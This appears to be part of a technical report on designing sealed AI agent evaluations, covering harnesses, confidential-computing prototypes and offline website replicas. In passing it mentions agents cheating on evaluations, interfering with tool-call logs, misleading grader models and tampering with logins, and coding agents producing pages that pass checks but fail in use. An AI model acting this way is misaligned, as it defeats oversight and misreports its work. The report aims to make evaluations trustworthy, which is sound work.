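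The choice of harness depends partly on what the parties want to test. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, distinguishes a model from a system, which is the model together with its user interface, data pipelines, safety filters and deployment context. The parties learn more about the model by using the evaluator's harness, while the owner's harness brings the test closer to the product. A faithful test of the product would also need the owner's safety filters. Anthropic's newest models, for example, have classifiers that can decline a request, and the API can then pass the request to another Claude model. The owner would have to load the classifiers and the second model into its compartment as well.

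If the owner's harness is public, the evaluator can run it. An unpublished harness is another secret, so the parties would have to decide which side of the boundary to run it on. Running it in the model compartment would give the owner's code there little new information, since the server already receives the full conversation. It would also reduce traffic, because the growing conversation would stay beside the model and only commands and results would cross the boundary. But the owner's code would then control what the model sees and when the run ends, and it could treat a test differently from ordinary use, much as Volkswagen's software did. The evaluator should at least keep its own log of commands, which it can do as long as the shell stays on its side.

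If the owner's harness ran in the evaluator's compartment, the evaluator's software might be able to read it. The owner would then depend on the egress block and the limits on the result to protect the harness, just as the evaluator depends on them to protect its tasks. This arrangement seems better for most tests, because the owner risks only the harness and the evaluator keeps control of the run. The evaluator could also run a sample of tasks under both harnesses and publish both scores to show how much the result depends on the choice of harness.

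### Agents that run inside the sandbox

Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI are complete programs that run in a terminal, and an evaluator can install them inside the sandbox next to the files they will edit. The program then calls the model from inside the sandbox, and Inspect no longer sends in each command from outside.

Inspect connects the agent program to the model through a bridge, which UK AISI's *Agent Bridge* describes. A small proxy inside the sandbox imitates the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google APIs at a local address. The agent program sends its requests to the proxy, which relays them to Inspect, and Inspect calls the model. The sandbox needs no internet connection, and the model's API key stays outside it. With two compartments, Inspect would forward these requests across the boundary like any others.

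The sandbox's network rules do not cover tools that run on the provider's servers, such as web search, so the bridge withholds them unless the evaluator grants them. It also logs a warning, because a missing tool would otherwise look the same as one the model did not use. Most of the ready-made agents in Inspect SWE, a companion package, grant web search by default, so an evaluator would have to switch it off. Requests must contain images and documents themselves, not links to them.

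The weakness of this set-up is its record of tool calls. Inspect logs every call to the model, but the agent program runs its own shell commands and reports the results itself. UK AISI describes the transcript as the agent's own account of its tool use, and warns that a model with administrator rights in the container could interfere with the bridge. This has little effect on scoring the repair, because the hidden tests run on the finished code, but it matters a lot to an evaluator looking for the kind of cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI recommends Inspect's native agents to anyone who needs a reliable record of tool calls.

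Agent programs may also use more than one model. Claude Code makes background calls to a smaller model, and the bridge sends those calls to the model under test unless the evaluator names a substitute. To reproduce the product exactly, the owner would have to load the smaller model too. The evaluator must not put the judge on the list of substitutes, because the agent can call any model on that list.

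With most current GPT models, Codex has the model write a short script that calls the tools. Inspect normally runs a tool outside the sandbox only if the model itself proposed that exact call, so it rejects the script's calls until the evaluator relaxes the rule. Evaluators should find such incompatibilities before sealing the system, while they can still change the configuration.

### What has to be loaded beforehand

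An agent evaluation uses many outside services that nobody notices while the internet is available. The table lists them, with a substitute for each.

| Needed during the test | Usual source | Substitute to load before sealing |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model | A commercial API | An open-weight model with its own graphics processor |
| Simulated user | A commercial API | The same open-weight model or another one |
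| Helper models and safety filters | The model owner's servers | Copies in the model compartment |
| Container images | A public registry | Finished images on the local disk |
| Inspect's helper programs for the sandbox | The Inspect package or a download at first use | A copy fetched in advance |
| Task files | A repository or cloud storage | Copies in the evaluator's compartment |
| Software packages | A public package index | A local mirror, or packages already installed in the image |
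| Web search | The model provider or a search company | A fixed collection of pages with a local search engine |
| Websites and logins | The live sites | Replicas with working accounts |
| DNS, which turns names into addresses | A network DNS server | A local server that knows the replicas' names |
| Clock | A network time server | A local clock, set at the start |

Container images are among the easier items. Inspect has an option for machines without a network connection that checks for every image at the start and stops before the first attempt if one is missing. An image's name can refer to different contents after its publisher releases an update, so UK AISI suggests fixing the version by its digest, a hash of the contents. In a sealed test, the evaluator could also give the digest to the owner in advance and later show, without revealing the image's contents, that it had not changed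 the image.

DNS is easy to forget. Hawk's sandboxes can reach a DNS server by default, but a container with its network switched off has no DNS. In the repair, the agent would look up the issue tracker by name, so something in the evaluator's compartment has to resolve that name. A substitute for the real network can also distort a task. In one of METR's configurations, a proxy accepts each connection before reaching the destination, so every port looks open to a scan. This would hardly affect a software repair, but it could ruin a test of hacking ability.

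A wrong clock can cause failures that look like the agent's mistakes. Some of METR's most isolated sandboxes receive no network time, so their clocks can drift. A second or two of drift is harmless, but certificates and login tokens expire, and logins to a replica built in March may fail in June. The evaluator could set the clock back to the date of the copy. A long run can outlast an attestation token, so the enclave's own software may need attention too.

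Cyber tests may be easier to take offline than most, because many of them already include their own network. UK AISI's open-source package *Inspect Cyber* defines each test with two configuration files, one for the evaluation and one for the infrastructure. The institute has used it for small puzzles and simulated company networks. An evaluator would still have to supply any documentation or software packages the agent expects to find online.

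### A second model for grading and conversation

UK AISI's *Inspect* has built-in components for model-graded scoring and multi-turn dialogue. The repair task needs neither for its main score, because the hidden tests either pass or fail. But an evaluator might want a judge model to assess whether the agent described its changes honestly, or a simulated user to answer the agent's questions about what the software should do.

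For an offline evaluation, the simplest choice of judge or simulated user is an open-weight model, which the evaluator can load itself. UK AISI's Inspect can run these models locally through vLLM, SGLang or Hugging Face's software. The judge and simulated user should both run in the evaluator's compartment, because the judge's prompt contains the grading criteria and the simulated user's prompt may contain facts that the agent has to ask for.

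A model's weights need memory roughly equal to the number of parameters times the bytes stored for each. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 gigabytes and one with 70 billion needs 140, more than a single 80-gigabyte H100 holds. At half a byte per parameter, a 120-billion-parameter model needs about 60 gigabytes and would fit on one H100 with some room left for the transcript, which matters because a 60-turn transcript is long. The evaluator's compartment would therefore need at least one graphics processor in confidential mode for a judge of this size, whereas the harness and the shell can run on an ordinary processor. The largest open models need a whole server, as GLM-5.1 did in Pour Demain's experiment.

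A judge model can run after the agent finishes, but a simulated user has to answer during the run. One open model could fill both roles with different prompts. To save hardware, the parties could let the model under test grade its own transcript, but that would undermine confidence in the grade. They could also load the judge onto the owner's processors after the run, but the grading criteria would then enter the owner's half of the system.

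An open-weight judge may be weaker than the commercial model the evaluator normally uses, so their scores may not be comparable. The evaluator can measure the difference beforehand by having both judges grade the same transcripts from a public model and checking a sample by hand. UK AISI warns that graders read text that the model under test controls, and a weaker judge may be easier to mislead. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI's staff could have corrected a bad grade afterwards by reading the transcripts, but nobody can do this if the transcripts are not allowed to leave the sealed system.

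## AgenTEE and Omega: separate protected machines for model, agent and tools

Inspect keeps the model apart from the tools, but it runs on ordinary computers and networks. In a sealed test, both the model and the tools would have to run on protected hardware. Two research prototypes divide agents on such hardware. AgenTEE, from Imperial College London, gives the agent program, the model and each third-party application its own confidential virtual machine, and connects them through protected shared memory. Omega, from the Technical University of Munich, puts many agents into a single confidential virtual machine and divides that machine internally.

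AgenTEE was designed for phones and similar devices, and Omega for cloud services. Neither was designed with evaluations in mind. Forough and colleagues surveyed the field and found several hardware building blocks that seem mature enough for targeted use, but no broadly established framework that combines them for agents.

### AgenTEE: a machine for each party

*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that one company supplies the model, another the agent program and others the applications, and that each may try to obtain the others' secrets. They all trust the processor and its firmware, but not the device's operating system or its hypervisor, the software that creates virtual machines and allocates memory and processor time to them. The threat model excludes physical attacks and side channels (indirect clues such as timing or patterns of memory access).

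This is close to a sealed evaluation, with the evaluator in the role of the agent's supplier. However, AgenTEE assumes that users trust their own device, so they type requests into an ordinary app, which passes them to the agent's machine. An evaluator could not send secret tasks through the host like this, but would not need to, because the tasks and the harness can both be kept in the evaluator's machine.

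AgenTEE uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). The hypervisor still manages memory and processor time, but firmware called the Realm Management Monitor checks every request that affects a protected machine. The parties have to trust this firmware, which has about 27,000 lines of code, instead of the hypervisor, which has about 300,000.

At start-up, each company loads a publicly available image that contains no secrets into its own machine. The machine opens an encrypted connection to its owner, who checks its attestation and then sends the secrets, such as the weights or the agent's code and prompts. The machines then set up their shared memory, and the agent's machine signals that it is ready. Unlike in the Gemini pilot, neither party would have to load its secrets into a machine that runs the other's software.

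### A channel the host cannot read

A confidential virtual machine normally has private memory and memory that it shares with the hypervisor. Two such machines can exchange data only through the shared memory, so they have to encrypt every message. *CAEC* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2025) changes the Arm firmware so that two confidential machines can share memory that the hypervisor cannot access. AgenTEE uses CAEC for its channels.

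Both owners must approve a channel between their machines. The firmware gives each machine a unique identifier and includes it in the attestation, so a hostile hypervisor cannot later swap in a different machine. Each owner checks the other's machine and gives that machine's identifier to their own. One machine then creates a region of shared memory, specifies which machine may join and sets that machine's access rights, such as read-only. The other machine reserves a region of the same size and specifies the first machine. The firmware connects the two only if it finds both entries. The machine that created the region can withdraw access at any time, and the other cannot pass its access on to a third.

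AgenTEE adds a 184-line Python module that divides the shared region into channels that carry messages in one direction at a time. At turn 13 of the 60-turn repair, the harness would write the conversation into one of these channels. The model server would read it, run the model and write the tool call into another channel, and the text would never leave protected memory.

In the CAEC tests, exchanging messages this way used up to 209 times fewer processor cycles than encrypting them with OpenSSL, a standard library. Messages also arrived 24 to 212 times faster, and the advantage grew with message size.

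The method is not available on the confidential machines that cloud providers sell today. AMD's SEV-SNP records a single owner for each page of memory and checks it at every access, so sharing a page between two machines would require new hardware. Abdollahi and colleagues know of no such obstacle in Intel's TDX, but Intel would have to change its TDX module.

An agent's conversation may not need shared memory, though. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) measured how long a message takes to cross such memory and return in *Airlock*, a later system. On a small development board, 256 kilobytes took 0.37 milliseconds. If encryption made this 212 times slower, the worst ratio in the CAEC tests, each exchange would take about 0.08 seconds, and the exchanges for all 60 turns of the repair would take less than five seconds. This estimate is rough and probably pessimistic, but it suggests that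 AMD and Intel machines could handle the traffic with ordinary encryption. Shared memory would matter more for larger data, such as the activations in Pour Demain's experiment.

### What the AgenTEE test measured

No commercial processor with Arm's extensions was available for the AgenTEE tests, or for the Airlock tests later in the year, so both used Radxa boards, cheap single-board computers, with software called OpenCCA that emulates the protected area. This emulation allows a rough estimate of speed but provides none of the hardware isolation.

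Abdollahi and colleagues built a chatbot and a travel planner and ran each with two small models, GPT-2 Medium and Llama 3.2 1B. They compared AgenTEE with two ordinary processes on one operating system and with two ordinary virtual machines. The table shows the median end-to-end times for nine queries and percentages recalculated from those times.

| Agent and model | Processes (seconds) | Ordinary virtual machines (seconds) | AgenTEE (seconds) | AgenTEE's overhead over processes | AgenTEE's overhead over virtual machines |
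|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, GPT-2 Medium | 93.45 | 96.29 | 98.25 | 5.14% | 2.04% |
| Chatbot, Llama 3.2 1B | 277.80 | 284.90 | 289.55 | 4.23% | 1.63% |
| Travel planner, GPT-2 Medium | 163.82 | 168.99 | 170.77 | 4.24% | 1.05% |
| Travel planner, Llama 3.2 1B | 462.31 | 473.26 | 485.18 | 4.95% | 2.52% |

The published overhead for the travel planner with Llama is 4.08%, but the published times give 4.95%. The headline figure of less than 5.15% holds either way, but it covers only end-to-end time. Inference alone slowed by about 6.6% for the chatbot with GPT-2 Medium. Much of the overhead comes from using virtual machines at all, since unprotected virtual machines were already 2.4 to 3.2% slower than processes.

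The test is weak evidence about agents with tools because it timed only the exchange between agent and model, with no shell, files or websites. The models ran on the board's main processor and took between one and a half and eight minutes to answer, so a small delay per message would have been a negligible part of the total. If a model ran on a graphics processor and answered within seconds, the same delay would be a larger share. The channel itself was probably fast, because in three of the four cases AgenTEE's end-to-end time exceeded its inference time by no more than 0.03 seconds.

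The Airlock test did include tools. Abdollahi and colleagues put an agent and its tools in one protected machine and a supervisor, which controls the agent's files and network connections, in another. The model, GPT-6.1 Sol, stayed outside and answered over OpenAI's API. The agent worked through 12 tasks from a benchmark called WildClawBench, six times each. The average local tool call took 1.28 seconds, compared with 1.04 in a single protected machine, an increase of 23%. The average task took 91.4 seconds instead of 85.7, an increase of 7%. Tool calls took no longer in disk-heavy tasks but 39% longer in network-heavy ones. These figures measure the delay from separating the tools from their supervisor, and separating them from the model could add a different delay.

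### Omega: many agents in one machine

AgenTEE's layout would require a cloud service with thousands of agents to run thousands of protected machines, each with its own operating system. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* therefore proposes one large machine, protected by AMD's SEV-SNP, with an NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode to run the model.

AMD's processors can divide such a machine by privilege level. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, each virtual processor runs at one of four levels at any given time, and level 0 is the most powerful. The hardware stores separate permissions for each level on every page of memory, and it blocks any read, write or execution that the current level's permissions do not allow. Level 0 starts with full access and the others with none. Software can grant only rights it has itself, and only to less privileged levels.

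Omega puts a small trusted monitor at level 0. The platform and the orchestrator run at level 1. The platform handles the graphics processor, storage and network, while the orchestrator starts the agents and checks their actions. The agents and the program that runs the model are all at level 2, so the hardware levels do not separate the agents from one another or from the weights. The platform has to separate them in software, by controlling which memory each program can address.

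Omega's threat model assumes an attacker who controls the cloud's hypervisor, host operating system, drivers, network and storage. Models, tools and agents count as untrusted until Omega has measured them. After that, Omega assumes that each component behaves according to its measurement, and it does not defend against an attacker who takes one over later. This assumption fits an evaluation poorly, because an agent with a shell writes new programs after the measurement. Like AgenTEE, Omega excludes physical attacks and side channels.

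When an Omega machine starts, the processor measures the monitor. SEV-SNP has no registers for later measurements, so the monitor stores them in a software version of the security chip that ordinary computers use for this purpose. The monitor loads the firmware, the firmware loads the platform, and the boot continues only if each measurement matches a reference value. The platform then attests the graphics processor and opens an encrypted channel to it. To check the machine, a user sends a random number and receives a hardware-signed report that covers this number, the graphics processor's report and a public key. The user and the machine then agree on a key for all further requests.

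Later reports reuse these measurements and add only the agent, the model, the policy, the input and the result. Attestation took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for a model, 1.6 for an agent and about 0.2 for the input and output. The time to measure a model grows with its size, so a frontier model would take much longer unless several processors shared the work.

When an agent needs the model's next output, it sends a request to the orchestrator, which checks the request against a policy and forwards it to the model program through shared memory. The output comes back the same way. If the agent then calls a tool, the orchestrator checks the call, and the platform sends it to a tool server outside the machine. A sealed test would have to run these tool servers inside the machine.

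### What a shared supervisor costs in trust

AgenTEE's layout better suits two parties that distrust each other. The model owner and the evaluator each choose the software in their own machine, and the only things both must trust are the hardware and its firmware.

In Omega, the parties would also have to trust the monitor, the platform and the orchestrator. This software controls the memory that holds the weights and the tasks, and the orchestrator has to read every message to check it. One bug in this software could expose both sides' secrets. The parties would have to agree on who writes it and approve every update together. The prototype's platform also uses Linux, which is too large for either party to audit in full.

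Abdollahi and colleagues raise a similar objection to a planned Arm feature that divides one protected machine into compartments under a supervisor. Every compartment must trust the supervisor, and the number of compartments is fixed at boot. Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sharing is caring* that Intel's TDX has the same structure, with room for one supervisor and three compartments.

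However, each machine in AgenTEE opens a connection to its owner at start-up, and the paper describes no step that closes it. The model's machine could use this connection to send the evaluator's prompts to the model owner. If the owner loaded secret serving code after the attestation, the evaluator could not tell.

MICA, the system in *Sharing is caring*, could close this gap because it attests the channels between machines as well as the code inside them. After a machine starts, it uploads a policy to the Arm firmware. The policy lists which other machines this machine may share memory with and what it may exchange with the host. The firmware removes all shared memory that the policy does not cover, checks the policy against those of the connected machines, and then freezes the policy. One attestation report covers the whole group of machines.

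In a sealed test, the model's machine could load its weights and then adopt a policy that allows only one channel, to the evaluator's machine. A third, very small machine could release the score, and both parties would read its code. The firmware would then enforce the block on outgoing data that is needed when the serving code is secret. On emulated Arm hardware, MICA added 2 to 4% to the boot time. Uploading a policy took about 1.5 seconds, and a report on three machines took 0.6 seconds. MICA does not prevent a program from signalling through the timing of its actions.

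Al Sadi and colleagues have built MICA only for Arm. On AMD or Intel hardware, the parties could put a supervisor at the highest privilege level of the model's machine and have it block every path except the boundary. They would then share some software again, but it would do much less than Omega's orchestrator because it would not have to read messages or manage agents. It could still read the weights, so the owner would want to audit it as carefully as the evaluator.

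Omega's internal divisions would be more useful within one party's compartment. The evaluator could choose its own supervisor and run the harness and hidden tests under it, at a higher privilege level than the agent's shell. The weights would be in a different machine, so their owner would not have to trust this supervisor with them.

### Starting and resetting the machines

Evaluators normally begin each attempt in a clean environment, so start-up time matters more to them than to a service that runs for weeks. On Omega's test server, which had two 96-core AMD processors, a confidential virtual machine took about 18.1 seconds to boot and an ordinary one about 6.5. Starting an agent inside an Omega machine that was already running was 181 times faster than booting a confidential machine, or about 0.1 seconds.

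A test with 100 tasks and five attempts at each needs 500 clean starts. Booting a new confidential machine for each attempt, one after another, would take about two and a half hours, compared with less than a minute for 500 starts inside Omega. An evaluator can save most of this time without Omega by booting its machine once and giving each attempt a new container, as Inspect does. The model's machine can keep running throughout, as long as the server erases its cache.

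The prototype lacked the isolation by privilege level, and its designers tested it without the measured boot. They estimated separately that switching between privilege levels would add at most 0.03% to the time a task takes, because switching to another level and back takes 24,465 processor cycles, or about 0.01 milliseconds. The estimate is plausible, but the other results describe agents that share a machine without Omega's main protection.

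SEV-SNP also limits a server to about 500 confidential machines at a time. Few evaluations would need more, and memory would probably run out first. In a test with idle agents, giving each agent its own confidential machine used more than ten times as much memory as Omega.

Storage is slower in a confidential machine too. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* reports 273,000 random reads of 4 kilobytes per second, against 380,000 in an ordinary virtual machine and 629,000 without virtualisation. For writes, the figures are 207,000, 247,000 and 285,000. Omega includes a storage engine that bypasses the operating system's kernel to reduce this loss. The difference would hardly affect a software repair, but it might affect a test that searches a large database.

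Messages between agents also took only a third to a seventh as long through Omega's shared memory as over HTTP between separate containers or machines. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* states in its introduction that the improvement over separate confidential machines is more than tenfold, but the largest in its evaluation is 7.4-fold. Part of the gain comes from replacing HTTP, which separate machines could also do.

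### Confining the agent's own programs

A confidential machine protects the programs inside it from outsiders but does not restrict what those programs do. Abdollahi and colleagues note in the Airlock paper that AgenTEE does not consider malicious agents. An evaluator whose agent writes and runs its own code therefore needs a sandbox within the protected machine. Inspect's containers, strengthened with gVisor, are the simplest choice.

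*Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) describes a stricter sandbox for parties that distrust each other. It runs untrusted code inside an SEV-SNP machine as WebAssembly, a restricted program format that web browsers also use. A manifest tied to the machine's attestation sets out what the code may do, and neither party can change it during the run. For code already running in WebAssembly, the hardware protection adds little overhead. This sandbox could work well for a grader if the model owner worries that it might leak the weights. It would be awkward for the repair, because the shell, the compiler and the project's tests would all need WebAssembly versions.

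Privilege levels can also protect the evaluator's secrets from the agent. *Enabling Extended SGX Enclaves inside Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) lists three earlier systems, Veil, Cabin and Wallet, that create small compartments whose security does not depend on the machine's operating system. The paper's own system, TEEVISOR, runs unmodified programs written for SGX, Intel's older enclave technology, in such compartments. If the evaluator kept the hidden tests in one, an agent that had taken over the kernel still could not read them.

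A virtual machine inside the confidential one would give the agent its own kernel, as UK AISI's Proxmox sandbox does on ordinary servers. Cloud support for such nesting is uneven. According to its *About nested virtualization* page, Google Cloud does not offer nesting on AMD or Arm processors, which rules out SEV-SNP. On Intel processors, the outer machine can use only Linux's KVM as its hypervisor, and programs in the inner machine may run slower by 10% or more. Google Cloud does not state there whether nesting works in a confidential machine, so an evaluator would have to test this first. On AMD hardware, a research system called Hecate uses the privilege levels to run an unmodified inner machine without the cloud provider's support for nesting.

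Microsoft offers a different kind of nesting on Azure, in preview. An ordinary virtual machine assigns some of its resources to child machines, and SEV-SNP protects the children from both the parent and Azure's host. The parent has no such protection, so it could not safely hold secrets, but the harness and the tools could run in separate child machines. The model would still need a machine with a confidential graphics processor. Microsoft says it is also investing in a next generation of these machines.

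Where nesting is unavailable, the evaluator can follow Airlock's layout and put the agent's shell in a second confidential machine beside the harness. The agent's machine has no disk or network connection of its own. It sends every request for a file or connection to the supervisor's machine, which checks the request against a policy and logs it. Even an agent that controlled its machine's kernel could not alter this log or read hidden tests on the supervisor's side. The log covers files and connections but not every command, so it would only partly replace the tool-call record that Inspect loses when an agent program runs inside the sandbox.

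## WebArena and its successors: websites copied for offline use

The agent's browser needs something to connect to, however the parties divide the machines. In the 60-turn repair, local servers have to provide the documentation page and the issue tracker. Researchers have copied websites for offline use for several years, mainly because experiments on live sites are hard to repeat. Their copies consist of ordinary web servers and databases, which should run in the evaluator's compartment without much change, even though they weren't made with enclaves in mind.

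### WebArena: real software on a private server

The best-known early collection is *WebArena*, by Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024). They avoided live sites because CAPTCHAs block automated visitors and content changes without notice, which makes it hard to compare agents fairly over time. They picked four common kinds of site from about 200 examples in their browser histories and set up one of each: an online shop, a discussion forum, the code-hosting platform GitLab and the back office of an online store. They added a map, a calculator, a scratchpad, user manuals and a copy of the English Wikipedia.

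Zhou and colleagues built WebArena's sites from open-source software that many real sites use and filled them with data sampled from real sites. GitLab's functions should therefore work as usual for an agent, including those that no task requires.

WebArena has 812 tasks. In one, the agent finds Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, plans a route between them on the map and writes the route into a file in a code repository. The grader reads the file, so any sequence of clicks that produces the right content passes. The best agent at the time, based on GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks, compared with 78.24% for people.

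Researchers still use WebArena, sometimes in corrected versions. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) reports a manual review of all 165 tasks in a smaller edition and warns that exact text matching and incomplete checks of the final state can change an agent's score even when what it achieved is the same. A newer release, WebArena-Verified, has audited tasks and answers, deterministic graders and versioned data, according to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026).

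The files needed to build an offline copy can also become unavailable. The experiments in *Web$hell* (2026) cover only 789 of the 812 tasks because the Wikipedia data for the other 23 could not be downloaded. An evaluator preparing a sealed test should keep their own copy of every file the replicas need.

### The Zoo: services that work together

WebArena's sites do not interact, as *MUZZLE* (2026) points out, so an order in the shop does not produce a confirmation email in a mailbox. Grinstead, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, from Mozilla, the University of California, Berkeley, and elsewhere, built a simulated web whose sites do interact, described in *From the Wild Web to the Zoo*. It puts email, identity management, shops, collaborative tools and web analytics on a single network. Researchers can inspect these services from the server side and reset them to a known state.

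Every address in The Zoo ends in .zoo. According to the project's code repository, *The Zoo* by bgrins, a DNS server translates these names into local addresses for the containers. A browser on the host sends its requests through a proxy, and a web server called Caddy passes each request to the right site and handles encryption. The sites include a code host (Gitea), a team chat, a forum, a shop, webmail and an offline Wikipedia. They are supported by a mail server and a login server that supports OAuth, the protocol used by many "sign in with" buttons.

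Malla and Siby (2026), in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, used The Zoo's forum and webmail to study attacks on web agents. They connected six sites of their own without changing the rest of the network. An evaluator could add a private project in the same way.

### Building a copy, step by step

A private domain ending such as .zoo avoids confusion with real addresses but also shows the agent that the site is artificial. Some copies made in 2026 use the real names. AIMING Lab's *WebHarbor* reproduces the 15 sites of WebVoyager, a benchmark that sends agents to live websites such as Amazon, Booking and GitHub. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) extended these copies so that they support all 643 WebVoyager tasks offline.

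Zhang and colleagues first save each page's structure, styling, logos and icons, using web archives where the live site restricts access. The saved pages look right, but their search boxes don't work.

Next, the builders reproduce the site's behaviour by writing filters, date pickers, sorting menus and forms, along with a server program that carries out what the user submits. In WebHarbor, coding agents such as Claude Code write the first version and people review it. The tasks determine which features the copy has to support, since copying all of Amazon would be impractical. Human review is essential because AIMING Lab saw the coding agents insert placeholder images, skip complicated layouts and produce pages that passed automated checks but failed in use. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes two typical repairs: restoring navigation to a page that an agent could not reach, and correcting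 a server that lost an update.

Zhang and colleagues then fill the database, mostly with records from public interfaces, data dumps and web archives, including Stack Exchange and OpenStreetMap. Where a record lacks a description or a picture, they have a model generate one. They label the generated text and images separately from the facts that the grader checks, so that they cannot make a correct answer ambiguous.

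Redirecting domain names is simpler. Zhang and colleagues run each copy as a local web server with a small SQLite database and route the site's real domain to it, so the agent reaches the copy by entering the usual address. In a sealed system, the evaluator's DNS server could redirect the domains by returning local addresses.

A browser also requires a certificate for that name, signed by an authority it trusts. No public authority should issue an evaluator a certificate for someone else's domain, so the evaluator has to create its own authority, sign a certificate for each replica and install the authority's root certificate in the sandbox. The Zoo uses a private authority, and its instructions explain how to import the root certificate into Firefox. Other programs may keep separate lists of trusted authorities. DDEV's *Network Test Environments*, a guide for web developers, describes a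 proxy that re-signs encrypted traffic and warns that any program that does not trust the new authority will fail. In the repair, the browser might work while Git or the package installer failed to connect, and the evaluator could mistake the failure for the agent's error.

Every attempt should start from the same state. Zhang and colleagues keep a read-only database for each site and make a fresh working copy before each attempt. AIMING Lab reports that copying takes less than a second, whereas resetting WebArena means restarting containers. When NorthCUA's builders test a site, they also keep their edits out of its starting records. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), each site's state is a JSON file that researchers can load, edit, reset and score. A browser cookie identifies each agent's state, so several agents can use one site at once without seeing each other's changes.

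To grade a run, Zhang and colleagues check the agent's answer and the final state of the database, which shows whether an agent that filled in a booking form submitted it. They also use the recorded run to check that the agent opened the required pages and used the required controls.

*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) grades from an event log instead. Its six mock sites record each meaningful action and its details. When an agent changes a shopping basket, for example, the log shows the item and the resulting quantity. Each task lists the events it requires, and the agent succeeds only if the log satisfies every condition. If a task requires two units and the agent adds a third, the agent fails. The 152 tasks contain 521 such conditions, and none needs a judge model, which could save the evaluator a confidential graphics processor in a sealed test.

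### The login in the 60-turn repair

If the project's issue tracker runs on Gitea, an open-source code host that The Zoo also includes, the evaluator can install Gitea and import the project's issues without capturing pages or rebuilding the site's behaviour. The evaluator would have to rebuild the parts the agent might need if the project used a commercial service.

When the agent opens the tracker, the local DNS server returns the replica's address, and the replica presents a certificate issued by the evaluator's certificate authority. The agent enters the username and password from its task description. Gitea checks them against its database, starts a session and gives the browser a cookie, which the browser sends with every later request. The starting database must therefore contain both the issue and an account with the right permissions. The password enters the model compartment as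 part of the conversation, so the evaluator should create it for the test and use it nowhere else.

Single sign-on would require a second replica, for the identity server. The tracker would send the browser to that server, which would check the password and send the browser back with proof of the user's identity. Both servers would need names, certificates and matching settings. If the login also required a code sent by email, the evaluator would have to add a mail server. Codes from an authenticator app would depend on an accurate clock.

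Many replicas leave out the login step. The ten applications in *SentinelBench* (2026) assume that a single user has already logged in. *WebFactory* (Fan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also starts its sites in logged-in sessions, and it disables CAPTCHAs. This is reasonable if the evaluator only wants to measure the repair, but the agent may not stay in the prepared browser. A coding agent might well request the issue from its shell through the tracker's API, where it would have no session. If the tracker used cookies like those in *OSWorld 2.0*, the agent might even see a separate copy of the tracker without its earlier changes. The evaluator should test access from both the browser and the shell before sealing the system.

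At the end of the run, the grader can check the tracker's database for the agent's comment. To learn whether the agent read the issue before changing the code, the evaluator needs the event log or the web server's request log.

### When the agent does something unexpected

An evaluator can replace a website with recorded pages, a rebuilt site, a generated site or a service that a language model simulates. The choice matters most when the agent takes steps the evaluator didn't expect. An agent repairing a bug, for example, might search the issue tracker for similar bugs and reopen an old issue.

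With recorded pages, the server can only return responses saved from earlier requests. A search with new words has no saved response, and reopening the issue changes nothing. Zhou and colleagues criticise earlier static collections because agents can reach only saved states. Recordings are still a good choice for the documentation page in the repair, because the agent only has to read it. BrowseComp-Plus similarly uses a fixed collection of pages for web search.

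A rebuilt site responds to new searches and stores changes only as its builders programmed it to. They usually build for particular tasks, so features those tasks do not need are likely to be missing. If the agent tries to reopen an issue and the button does nothing, it may waste turns or conclude that it lacks permission, and the grader may count a sensible approach as a failure. Running the original software, as WebArena does with GitLab, avoids most of this problem.

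Generated sites need less manual work. Fan and colleagues use a language model to help create layouts, content and procedures for ten kinds of site. Chae, Park and Ritter use language models to turn real sites into working copies with programmed checks (*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, 2026). Because the builders can inspect all the data, they can calculate the correct answers.

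Generated sites can be too simple. *WebForge* (2026) describes sites that imitate outside services with fixed JSON data and handle basic logins inside the browser. A fixed reply may be wrong as soon as the agent sends an unusual request, and an agent that can edit the browser's storage might be able to change its own login. WebForge adds pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays to make its sites less tidy. Generated tasks can also be faulty. Fan and colleagues found that only 31.3% of the tasks a model wrote without information about the site could be carried out, compared with 86.3% when the model had the site's structure and data.

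A language model could also simulate the service itself by reading each request and writing a reply. None of the replicas above works this way, so the faults described here are predictions. The model could answer a search that nobody had foreseen, but it might also list different issues when the search is repeated, accept a wrong password or confirm that it had reopened an issue that never existed. The evaluator could prevent some of this by keeping the records in a database and letting the model write only the text, but would then have to do much of the work of building a site. The model would need its own graphics processor, as a judge model does, and would slow down every request. It seems better suited to playing a colleague who replies to the agent's comment than to running the issue tracker.

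### The case for live sites

Copies cover only a small part of the web. WebArena has four main sites and WebHarbor has 15, whereas *WebRetriever* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) has 1,550 tasks on 800 live sites. The researchers chose the 30 busiest sites in each of eight sectors and added specialist ones. They argue that offline tests reveal too little about how agents explore and cope with changing pages. This is a strong objection to using copies to test general web skills, since an agent that can use a familiar shop may still fail on an obscure government site. It matters less for the repair, which needs one tracker and one page of documentation.

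Tests on live websites also have problems. AIMING Lab reports that CAPTCHAs and regional blocks make several WebVoyager sites effectively inaccessible, and that the benchmark's tasks never require a login. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) audited the same benchmark in *Emergence WebVoyager* and found ambiguous tasks and differences in how researchers ran them, which make scores hard to compare. When a page changes and breaks a task, Dong and colleagues replace it with another of similar difficulty, so two agents tested a year apart may face slightly different sets of tasks.

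Agents can score very differently on copied sites than on live ones. Zhang and colleagues ran several agents on their offline version of WebVoyager and, for five of them, compared the results with live scores published by the agents' developers.

| Agent | Published live score (%) | Offline copy (%) | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fara1.5-4B | 80.8 | 68.0 | 12.8 |
| OpenWebRL-4B | 74.1 | 47.1 | 27.0 |
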